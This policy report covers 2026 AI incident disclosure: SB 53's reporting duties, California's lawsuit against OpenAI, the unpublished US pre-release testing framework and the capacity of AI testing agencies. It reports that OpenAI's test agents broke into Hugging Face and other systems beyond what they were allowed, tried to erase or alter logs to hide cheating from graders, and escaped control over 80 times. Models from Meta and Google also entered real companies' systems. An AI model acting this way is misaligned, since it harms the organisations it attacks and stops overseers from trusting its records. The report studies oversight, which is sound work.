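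The public learned of Meta's case from The Information, a technology news outlet that cited unnamed sources before Meta issued its statement, according to Shepparton News' *Meta’s AI model hacked another company during testing*. Fortune (2026) dates this to 6 August, while a letter from Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) puts Meta's disclosure on 5 August. Meta said that Irregular, a company it had hired to run the test, had accidentally given one of Meta's models access to the internet. The model then broke into another organisation's systems. Meta promised a report when its investigation was complete, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026).

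*Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (Huo, 2026) described Meta's statement as "very brief and vague". The statement did not name the victim, which can be reasonable because a company that has just suffered a break-in may not want to attract another. But without the name, outsiders could ask only Meta about the damage and how quickly it had warned the victim. By contrast, Hugging Face had published its own report, which the public could compare with OpenAI's.

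Google waited longer to disclose its incidents. According to Willison (2026), it knew in July about three cases in which its model had entered real companies' systems, but disclosed them only in September, when the Wall Street Journal asked. Google said the cases didn't warrant public disclosure because the model had done no harm and had stopped each time it realised the company was real. That is a fair reason not to treat the cases as an emergency, but a weaker reason for saying nothing, because researchers trying to work out why OpenAI's agents kept going would have learned something from a model that stopped.

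Government testers have also had incidents to disclose. In August, AISI reported that agents in its own hacking tests had taken unauthorised actions directed at real people and organisations, according to the Center for AI Safety.

### Did OpenAI have to report the breach?

California's SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws on frontier AI in force that summer. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), by two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, compares the breach with that law's definition of a critical safety incident and concludes that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report it.

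Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, and the breach injured nobody. The fourth concerns deception and has three required elements.

1. **The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring.** Arnold and Llerena thought this was possible, since the agents got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen answers. But the agents might simply have used every means available, and in July the public didn't know whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.
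2. **This happened outside a test designed to elicit the behaviour.** Arnold and Llerena thought this element was arguably met. OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack in a controlled setting, and as far as anyone knew it had not designed the test to provoke an attack on a real company.
3. **The incident demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk.** They considered this the hardest element to satisfy. The breach caused little financial damage and was a long way from the mass injuries or billion-dollar losses that the law has in mind.

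The case for the first element, the use of deceptive techniques, became stronger in August. Mission Local reported that the outside investigators found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. In its report, OpenAI says that models sometimes tried to erase or alter records so that the automated graders would not notice them cheating. It adds that the attempts it observed did not affect the logs that its graders and monitors see, and that it found little evidence of attempts to fool human reviewers. Even a failed attempt to deceive a developer's monitoring is arguably a use of deceptive techniques.

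The third element also seems more likely to be met after OpenAI's report, which describes the agents' hacking abilities as "a critical shift in the security landscape". If OpenAI believes this, it would struggle to argue that the incident revealed no material increase in risk, though it could still argue that the increase fell well short of catastrophe. By the end of August, one could reasonably argue that the breach was reportable.

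California had already taken the opposite view on 10 August, when an official from the state's Office of Emergency Services (OES) told legislators that the breach "did not meet the threshold". The two detailed reports on the agents' behaviour came out more than two weeks later.

This order of events illustrates Arnold and Llerena's main objection to the law, which is that a company must determine whether its model was deceptive and how much the risk has grown before it knows whether it must report. A report should help officials answer those questions. Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report a stolen model or a loss of control even if nobody is hurt, and would allow more time to report incidents that don't need an urgent response. In 2025, by contrast, legislators narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, according to a California Assembly analysis.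 OpenAI has since asked the state to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

A broader definition would not have been enough to prevent the attack on Hugging Face. If the law had covered what OpenAI's staff found on 5 July, the report would have been due on 20 July under California's 15-day deadline, a week after the attack ended. Under New York and Illinois's 72-hour deadline, it would have been due on 8 July, three days before the break-in began. Officials would then have had three days to understand the report and persuade OpenAI to stop the tests it had just resumed. For Anthropic's incidents, a deadline that runs from discovery would not have started for months, because nobody had discovered them.

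### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had influence over OpenAI that didn't depend on SB 53, because in 2025 he had signed a binding agreement that let the company restructure in return for security commitments. By early September he had opened an investigation into the breach, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a POLITICO report. He then issued a subpoena for information, and on 16 November he sued.

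The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards, misled the public about how carefully it tested them, and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. It also describes other attacks by OpenAI's agents, including some on foreign government databases that hold sensitive health information. According to the complaint, OpenAI recently admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

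The state therefore got the number from OpenAI, during an investigation that began after the Hugging Face attack became public. The complaint's introduction doesn't mention any incident reports, and the statutes on its first page concern unfair business practices and public nuisance. Outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI reported any of the 80 cases to the OES, because SB 53 exempts those reports from public records requests. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the law.

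The number is also hard to interpret because the introduction to the complaint doesn't explain what OpenAI counted as a loss of control. Eighty break-ins at other organisations would be far more serious than 80 cases of an agent briefly reaching a website it should not have visited. The public would need at least a rough breakdown to know which is closer to the truth.

Bonta accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. According to the complaint, the company answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If that is accurate, a private demand from a law enforcement officer produced little more than the public already had. This suggests that confidentiality alone won't make a company candid with an official who can sue it. It doesn't refute the argument that companies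 are more candid in confidence, because supporters of confidential disclosure usually have in mind a recipient that won't use the information to sue.

OpenAI can contest these allegations in court. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) notes that CyberScoop asked the company for comment, but includes no reply. OpenAI's defence will probably draw on its August report, in which the company said that the agents' actions were unintended, that the tests ran in an environment designed to isolate them, and that the attack had no effect on customers' data. OpenAI also said that the safeguards in its commercial products would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. The state would presumably reply that OpenAI chose to run the tests without those safeguards.

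### If the companies had told only governments

If OpenAI had reported the breach only to officials in July, the public would still have known that an AI system had attacked Hugging Face, because Hugging Face found the attack and announced it. People might not have known whose system it was, though Hugging Face had enough evidence to help identify OpenAI and might eventually have named it. California's OES would have described the breach in its annual report in January 2027, without naming the company.

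The difference would probably have been greater for Anthropic, which looked for break-ins because it had read about OpenAI's. Two of its three victims had noticed nothing. Officials could have produced the same result by privately warning other developers to check their records, and Frontier Model Forum members already have an agreement for sharing such news. But someone would have had to decide to pass the warning on, whereas OpenAI's announcement reached every developer on the same day, including those outside the Forum.

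Private warnings were also useful because they gave the people who could fix a problem some time to do so before attackers heard about it. OpenAI reported a vulnerability to the software's maker on 6 July, and Anthropic told the victims three days before it told the public.

The cases also give companies a reason to disclose less. OpenAI published more than Meta or Google, and of the three, California sued only OpenAI. Its conduct may well have been worse, so the suit doesn't prove that the state punished openness. But Arnold and Llerena warn that as long as reporting is almost entirely voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than those that don't. Requiring every developer to report would reduce that disadvantage.

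All of this evidence comes from incidents that somebody revealed. It leaves out any break-in that a company concealed, as well as any that a company reported to a government, fixed and warned the victim about without the news leaking. KQED's reporters asked how often models had escaped without the company disclosing it, and found that nobody in Sacramento or Washington could answer. The public now has a partial answer for OpenAI, because the company gave the attorney general's office a figure of more than 80 and the attorney general chose to publish it.

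## The unpublished US testing framework of 2026

In the summer of 2026, while OpenAI was investigating its agents' attack on Hugging Face, the US government finished a framework for testing powerful AI models before release and decided not to publish it. Bank examiners, by contrast, keep their findings secret but enforce public rules. Critics of confidential disclosure argue that private channels let companies and officials avoid scrutiny, and no other case tests this criticism as fully.

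### From compulsory reports to voluntary tests

The US government first required confidential reports from frontier developers in 2023. Under an executive order that President Biden signed that October, a company training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations had to tell the government about the training, the measures protecting the model's weights and the results of its safety tests. The order itself was public, so anyone could see which models it covered. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

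The government then relied on voluntary testing agreements, and by May 2026 CAISI had agreements with five American developers. That month Trump nearly brought back mandatory requirements through a draft order that, according to The Next Web, would have imposed a 90-day review before release and given the government formal authority to evaluate frontier models. He cancelled the signing on 21 May over concerns that it "could dull America's edge on AI technology". On 2 June he signed a narrower, voluntary version, Executive Order 14409.

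### What Section 3 of the order provides

Section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to produce a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework.

The benchmark is a process for measuring how good models are at hacking, with a threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The director of the NSA makes the "determination", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. This could mean setting the threshold, applying it to each model, or both. IAPS thinks the director decides which models are covered. Iris Liu, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), thinks the director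 does both, which seems the better reading because the order gives neither job to anyone else.

Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building is covered. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can help choose those partners. The partners get early access so they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banks.

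The order's 30 days are the period before release to the trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as the period before public release. If a developer planned to give a model to a group of banks on 1 June and to the public on 1 July, the government could have it from 2 May.

Government access is subject to confidentiality, security and nondisclosure requirements, which the order leaves to the framework. In *New AI Executive Order*, the law firm Jenner & Block expects these protections to be critical for developers who want to stop their models from spreading further, including through public disclosure requests. Depending on the wording, the same requirements could also stop officials from telling the public what they found.

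Section 3 doesn't authorise any compulsory licence or permit for releasing a model. Under a standard clause at the end, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court.

The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, and most of the later dispute is about the framework.

### What CAISI stopped publishing

A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal cited unnamed sources in reporting that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the story. The instruction came amid growing concern that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI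 was already doing. The Journal expected CAISI to keep testing models and working with other agencies.

CAISI's halt on publishing research was only partial, although ABC News reported in November that it had stopped publishing its research. NIST's list of publications includes assessments of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released after the order. It also includes a joint assessment with AISI. According to a letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), CAISI and AISI assessed Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in July. More recently, CAISI has published advice on handling incidents during training and testing, and a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people with a task.

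NIST lists no assessment of an American model since June. Such assessments were already rare. In 2024, CAISI's predecessor and its British counterpart published joint tests of American models, but the later evaluations on NIST's list that name a developer cover Chinese models, including DeepSeek's.

Americans can now read their government's assessments of Chinese models but not of the American models it has tested. This may be partly because the Chinese models are open-weight. Anyone can download and run them, so CAISI can test them without a company's permission or a nondisclosure agreement.

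Members of both parties have objected. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to the White House on 30 June, asking it to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". In the letter, included in the Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), he supports the NSA's involvement but argues that open findings help other researchers. He adds that CAISI's public work on flaws in DeepSeek's models lets businesses avoid unsafe products.

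Ro Khanna, a Democratic representative from California, wrote to the Commerce Secretary on 13 August. He complained that CAISI's latest reports on Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship, although the Trump administration's AI Action Plan had told CAISI to study these and publish its findings where appropriate. Khanna also asked why CAISI had been unable to publish assessments, why it had removed documents about its testing agreements with companies, and why it kept losing its leaders.

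The letters show that concern about the halt is bipartisan. Both rely heavily on arguments about competition with China, so they are weaker evidence that either party wants the government to publish unflattering results about American companies.

### A finished framework that stayed private

The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was complete. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. An official refused to describe the contents, and said more generally that materials being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

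White House staff went through the framework with companies the next day. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and various smaller companies attended, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that only companies taking part would get the details, which left other companies, researchers and allied governments without a clear idea of what the framework contained.

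People briefed on the meetings described some of the contents to Axios, which published them in Axios' *Scoop*:

- A covered model is closed-source (its developer keeps the weights private), has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risks".
- Open models are excluded, and nothing in the framework restricts them once they have been released.
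- During the review, the models stay in high-security environments, with limits on which employees can use them and detailed logs of who does.
- Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review.

The access logs are a sensible precaution because investigators could use them if a model leaked. Excluding open models is more questionable. CAISI can test an open model after its release, but by then anyone may have a copy, so a review before release would be especially useful.

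The companies were also told they should submit models as close to public release as possible. Testing a nearly finished model shows more accurately what customers will get, but it leaves the developer less time to change anything. This weakens one of the better arguments for confidential disclosure, that officials can learn of a danger early.

### The lawsuit

On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a non-profit organisation, used the Freedom of Information Act to ask four government bodies for the framework's text, participants, terms of participation and legal authority. It did not ask for the benchmark or the threshold. The Office of the National Cyber Director replied ten days later that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources, according to a court filing by Protect Democracy (2026).

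Protect Democracy sued on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) argues that Congress cannot oversee a programme whose terms it has not seen and that courts cannot review decisions they cannot identify. It also argues that the case is urgent because developers release new models every few weeks or months, and the government may have reviewed several under the secret rules before an ordinary lawsuit ends.

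Others asked for publication at about the same time. Rocco, in *More Than Two Dozen Organizations Urge White House*, counts 28 organisations behind a letter to Trump dated 9 September. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that the signatories came from both left and right.

By mid-September, the White House science office had handed over 132 pages, but officials had redacted nearly everything. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises the AI industry, shared the pages in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). They showed little more than that the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions.

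The organisation then narrowed its request, but on 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite a September agreement between the two sides. The government still had to list what it was withholding, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the list.

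| Withheld records | Pages | Stated grounds |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July 2026 | 7 | National security; Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act; privileged government communications |
| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May 2026 | 7 | Privileged government communications |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | National security; Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act; confidential business information |

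Some of the grounds for withholding the framework itself look weak. The national security exemption covers only properly classified information, but in August the White House official described the framework as unclassified. Officials may have classified it later, which the rules sometimes allow even after someone has requested the records, or the White House official may have spoken imprecisely. The government now says that releasing the records could cause "grave damage to national security", and judges usually defer to such claims.

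The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act protects information that companies share about cyber threats. It is hard to see how the Act covers seven pages of government-written rules unless they contain such information.

The exemption for privileged communications mostly protects advice and deliberation within the government. Courts have generally refused to let agencies use it to hide rules they are already applying, and officials had discussed the framework with outside companies. But the government also relies on a privilege for presidential communications, which can cover finished documents. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these grounds.

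The messages naming trusted partners begin on 25 June, more than a month before the date on the framework, so officials were approving organisations before they had finished the rules. The government also said that the partners' names came from confidential customer lists it had received, so an organisation that was not already a customer of a leading AI company may have had little chance of being selected.

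The government identified only one record on the scheme's legal basis, the draft order, which predates the signed version by nine days. A voluntary scheme may not need a special statute, but choosing who gets early access to a powerful model can help some organisations and harm others, even when the developer agrees to every choice.

### The case for secrecy

The best argument for secrecy is that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can and cannot detect. Hickok (2026) accepts this argument in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, despite criticising the order.

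Another defence is that the process is too immature to publish. A commentary in Semafor argues that the government isn't hiding much because "there isn't a ball to hide yet". It compares AI to the aeroplanes of the 1920s, which took decades of science and regulation to make safe. On this view, nobody can yet certify a model as safe. The framework mainly gives the government a head start on new abilities, which it would want to keep private anyway because they could be useful for both attack and defence.

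Immaturity is a weak reason to keep rules secret, because an agency can publish them as a draft and ask for corrections, as CAISI has done with its guide to measuring how much AI helps people. The head start is a stronger reason for secrecy about particular abilities, but it also gives the public more reason to ask who makes the decisions.

Companies have their own reasons to want confidentiality. They don't want competitors to learn about an unreleased model or see their customer lists, and they could refuse to join a voluntary scheme that exposed either. *National cyber director* (Starks, 2026) reports that Cairncross, speaking on 1 October, urged closer collaboration with industry and warned against overregulation. But companies would lose very little if the public could read the general rules for the review.

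Officials could publish the rules for using a test without publishing the test itself. Suppose the benchmark has 200 hacking tasks, and a model is covered if it completes 120. Publishing the tasks would help attackers and let developers train for the test. Officials could keep the tasks and the pass mark secret but announce that a model is covered if it can break into well-defended networks without human help. They could also publish how long a review lasts, who makes the decision and how a company can challenge it.

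Two critics with different views of regulation draw a similar line between what the government should publish and what it can keep secret. In *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, Juan Londoño (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accepts secrecy for details that could help someone carry out a cyberattack, but finds no justification for hiding the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging it. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) supports reviews before release in principle and points to export controls. For decades, the government has published thresholds for encryption and computer hardware so that companies know which products need approval, while keeping its assessment methods classified.

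Companies can work around a published threshold. De Mooy points out that a company can keep its training just under a limit on computing power, or improve the model with later training that uses little computing power. Officials could reduce this problem by publishing a general description of the abilities that matter, keeping the pass mark secret and changing the criteria as models improve.

### Checking the NSA's test

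Liu mainly objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider has the job of catching mistakes. This is a serious problem for a secret benchmark, even if the government publishes all the rules around it.

AISI published the limits of its Mythos tests, so readers could allow for them. If the classified benchmark had similar limits, officials might wrongly conclude that a model was harmless, and outside experts could not correct them. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group, similarly argues that the public cannot judge the quality or relevance of benchmarks it cannot see.

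Publishing the tasks would expose such flaws but defeat much of the purpose of the test. Liu instead wants the Defense Department to appoint research centres that already do classified work, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, to assess the standards. These centres have secure buildings and suitable experts, and they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. Liu concedes that the extra step would take time and money but thinks both are manageable.

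This would help with technical mistakes but less with political pressure, because the centres are independent of AI companies but rely on government sponsors, and several already work with the agencies they would be checking. Hickok notes that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. Either a summary or a role for the office would provide a check from outside the executive branch, and committees that already handle classified material could see the benchmark itself.

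### Who gets early access

Nobody has published the criteria for choosing trusted partners. De Mooy says roughly 100 organisations have early access. A partner can use a new model to find and fix flaws in its own systems before attackers have anything similar, while a competitor outside the group must wait. Protect Democracy adds that the partners' clients don't know whether their suppliers have this advantage.

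Londoño warns that secrecy invites suspicion of cronyism. People may suspect that whether a model passed depended on whether its developer had friends in the White House. No public evidence proves favouritism, but officials who chose partners fairly have no published criteria to cite in their defence.

The government has a reasonable case for withholding some names, because a list of partners could show thieves where to look for an unreleased model and might reveal which hospitals or utilities had not yet been able to protect themselves. Those risks don't justify hiding the criteria. Liu proposes that NIST consult the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria based on what an organisation does. A water company could then see whether it qualified and apply, even if the list of successful applicants stayed confidential.

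Citing reporting by Semafor, Stan (2026) also complains in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the largest companies saw the framework and commented on a draft, while smaller and open-source developers were mostly left out. Forlini reports that some smaller companies attended the August meeting, which suggests that the exclusion was not complete.

The framework excludes open models and probably most less advanced ones, which also limits the disadvantage. It matters most to a company about to catch up with the leaders. Such a company needs to know whether its next model will be covered, what security it must provide and how long the review might delay its release. It can ask the government, but its larger competitors have already read the rules and helped shape them.

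This objection applies far more to the rules than to the benchmark. Showing the rules only to chosen companies treats developers unequally, while keeping the tasks secret from all developers does not, at least if officials share results on the same terms. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that helped lead the September letter, compares the situation to banking, where outside auditors need to know how regulators define a violation.

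### Challenging a decision

The order gives a developer no way to appeal if it thinks the government has made a mistake, and no public document explains what happens if a review runs past 30 days. De Mooy wants the government to give a written explanation, with narrow redactions for national security, and to let the developer appeal to another authority. Under this proposal, the developer could release the model if the government took no action before the deadline. Officials who wanted to restrict it for longer would have to identify their legal power to do so.

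A company unhappy with a voluntary review can leave, but the government has other ways to apply pressure. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models, so a developer has reason to worry about what might happen if it refuses.

This is mainly a problem with the rules, since officials could publish deadlines and an appeal process without revealing anything about the tests. But a secret benchmark makes appeals harder, because a developer may need to see the task its model supposedly completed to dispute the result. Officials could let the developer's cleared staff see the task, or ask a cleared reviewer from another agency to repeat the test.

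### How far companies avoid scrutiny

The evidence that officials have avoided scrutiny is strong. They have withheld the rules they apply, the legal advice about those rules and the criteria for choosing partners, and they stopped CAISI's public reports shortly after a new order expanded the government's role. The evidence about companies is more limited. Nothing public shows that a developer has used the framework to conceal a dangerous result, and developers must still publish transparency reports under California's SB 53.

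The framework's nondisclosure terms could interfere with those reports, because SB 53 does not apply where it conflicts with a federal contract. Outsiders cannot judge how likely this is without seeing the terms. Publishing a blank copy of the agreement would settle the question without revealing anything about any company's model.

Outsiders also can't tell which companies decline a review or what happens to the models that go through one. De Mooy proposes annual unclassified figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. These would be similar to the NRC's public figures on nuclear plants. If a review led to restrictions on a model, the government would promptly tell the public why.

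De Mooy also suggests letting companies advertise that a model has completed the review, which would reward them for taking part. Customers could make little use of that claim today because they don't know what the government tests, whether a model can fail, or whether a company may release one that fails.

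## Can governments absorb and act on what they are told?

Publishing the rules of the American review would not improve the review itself. A confidential report protects the public only if the officials who receive it can tell whether it is right and act on it. They need expert staff, suitable computers, secure rooms, enough time, legal power, and independence from politicians and from the companies they test. CAISI, AISI, the EU's AI Office and California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) each fall short on at least one of these, and their shortfalls differ.

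### Staff and money

CAISI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also counts half of a $10 million federal loan, which brings CAISI's funding this year to about $15 million and makes AISI's almost six times as large. Both ratios roughly match AISI's own figure of £66 million a year (about $88 million). AISI also has more than 100 technical staff, which Transformer says is more than three times CAISI's staff. This suggests that CAISI has about 30 people.

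Both budgets may grow. In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for AISI. The Trump administration has asked Congress to raise CAISI's budget to $27 million in fiscal year 2027, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). The request, made in April, includes $5 million for work that covers "research and publishing of evaluations of frontier models". Two months later, officials reportedly told CAISI to pause its public reports. Transformer reported that House spending rules limited a separate bill to $20 million for CAISI, while another draft would have authorised $100 million.

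Money alone may not attract the right people. AISI pays staff below its senior leadership at most £145,000 a year, and The Star reports that many of its staff gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, points out that special hiring rules would let CAISI recruit faster but wouldn't close the pay gap.

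| Body | Money and staff | Must companies give it information? | Can it stop a release? | Answers to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | $10 million a year, or about $15 million with the loan; perhaps 30 staff | No | No | Commerce Department and, informally, the White House |
| AISI | £66 million a year, plus the new £120 million; over 100 technical staff | No | No | UK science department |
| AI Office | Funded through the European Commission; can use outside experts for tests | Yes | It can make a company withdraw a model from the market | European Commission |
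| California's OES | Part of the state's emergency service; no testing role under SB 53 | Yes, incident reports and internal-use summaries | No | Governor of California |

The AI Office and the OES are better judged by how many of their staff can read a technical report on a frontier model and notice what is missing than by their total headcounts. The AI Office does much besides frontier safety, and the OES mostly deals with disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. The EU AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to test models on its behalf, so the AI Office can borrow skills it lacks. The OES has hired at least one specialist, Michael Chen, who helped write Carnegie's study of SB 53, but it has no right to test the models behind the summaries it receives from companies.

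### Computers and secure rooms

Khan thinks raw computing power is a smaller problem for CAISI than staff, because testing a model takes far less of it than training one. Building classified computing facilities is harder. CAISI's staff also need security clearances, and other agencies need a way to send them classified data. Khan says these arrangements don't yet exist in usable form and may prove harder to set up than gathering the intelligence was. One of the main arguments for confidential disclosure is that officials can combine a company's findings with classified knowledge. These obstacles weaken that argument, because the people who understand the model must be allowed to see the classified information.

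AISI is more worried about the cost of computing, even though it has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing facilities. In July it warned that cheap tests can understate a model's hacking ability and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). Its earlier tests of Mythos had shown that the model kept improving as the testers let it process more text. A test that costs little compared with training a model can still be a heavy expense for an agency with $10 million a year. If the agency runs a cheaper test, it may wrongly tell ministers that a model is harmless, and they may then be less careful than if nobody had tested it.

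### One finding in a 30-day review

Suppose a developer gives the US government a model on 2 May and plans to release it to trusted partners on 1 June. The review's real timetable is secret, but AISI's early account of its own work gives an idea of how much testing could fit into that time. At AISI's fastest pace, automated tests take a week and manual checks take another.

- **2 May:** Testers get access. They have already designed their experiments.
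- **9 May:** Automated tests suggest that the model can break into well-defended company networks.
- **16 May:** Experts have confirmed the result by hand.
- **1 June:** Trusted partners get the model.

That leaves 16 days for everything else. AISI may need several more weeks to study a large jump in ability, the company needs time to repair its safeguards, and the testers need time to attack the repaired version. They would probably have to skip some of this work, even though a model with such a jump in ability needs it most.

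The May draft of the order allowed a review of up to 90 days, but some people in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Testers working at the same pace would confirm the finding on the day of release if they had 14 days, and almost eleven weeks before release if they had 90.

If the testers object on 30 May, the signed order gives them no power to stop the release. They can ask the company to wait, or take the matter to the White House, which has other ways to act. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested the model in question a few days earlier, and its director was reportedly briefed on the model's abilities, but the tests and the people who understood the model best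 apparently had little influence on the decision. Transformer describes the decision as the result of a contest among people close to the president, including the Treasury secretary and the White House chief of staff.

In Britain, AISI couldn't stop the release either. In the EU, the AI Office could order a withdrawal, but it might not receive the Model Report until the model goes on the market, so it would probably use its strongest powers after customers already have the model. In California, the finding might reach the OES in the next quarterly summary.

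### What happens when the tester is busy

In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a federal law that would require CAISI testing of the most capable models before their public release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline because it lacked staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty.

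Khan's main objection is that such a requirement binds companies only as far as CAISI has the capacity to test. When CAISI is overloaded, companies no longer have to be tested, so the law is weakest when the most new models are arriving.

An agency can look large enough on paper and still miss many models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that CAISI has three teams, that each takes a month to test one model, and that companies submit 30 models a year. The teams can test 36 models a year, which seems ample. But companies don't spread their models evenly over the year. If models arrive at random, at an average of 2.5 a month, the chance that exactly *n* arrive in a given month is

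P(n) = e^(−2.5) × 2.5ⁿ ÷ n!

In about one month in four, at least four models arrive. Only three can be tested in time, so the average number released untested each month is

1 × P(4) + 2 × P(5) + 3 × P(6) + … ≈ 0.41

which is about one model in six. With two teams the share would be 35%, and with four it would be 7%. The real share could be higher, because competitors may release models at around the same time, and a company with a worrying model could choose to submit it in a busy month.

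Khan suggests either paying for enough capacity or changing what happens when CAISI misses the deadline, for example by giving it a limited extension. With an extension, a fourth model in the example would wait a month, and the three teams would usually catch up because they have some spare capacity over the year. But developers could lose sales through no fault of their own. Officials could also use extensions to stall a company they disliked, so the law would need to limit how many extensions officials could take.

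### Findings that changed a product

Government tests have led developers to change their safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, worked to fix weaknesses that AISI and CAISI had found. More recently, in spring 2026, an AISI team took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model, according to The Star. Xander Davies, who leads the team, said that companies try to fix the problems and report back. The Star also reports that AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that AISI's pre-release tests have uncovered dozens of vulnerabilities.

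Some of these findings eventually became public. Transformer notes that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have looked for other things, or asked the companies not to mention what it found. It is capable of this work, since it earlier found two previously unknown flaws in OpenAI's systems.

Outsiders know much less about the repairs. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Computer Weekly that the government works with developers to find and fix vulnerabilities before the systems come into wide use. That describes the aim but not how often the repairs work. A repair may stop the exact attack that testers used and fail against a slightly different one. AISI could publish totals that would be of almost no use to attackers: how many flaws it found, how many the company fixed before release,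 and how often its testers got through again afterwards.

There is less evidence that test results have affected when developers release models. The Trump administration delayed GPT-5.6 before approving it, but Transformer reports that CAISI was only peripherally involved in that decision. The delay therefore doesn't show that a developer or a government held back a model because of what testers found.

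### Political independence

CAISI has struggled to keep a director. In April 2026, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, then replaced him with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's science office in Trump's first term. According to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), Burns was still in the process of joining. Transformer reports that the White House removed him four days into the job, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic. Axios reported that Fall resigned in July after three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). CAISI still had no permanent leader in November.

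In October, the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official said problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary. A month later, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

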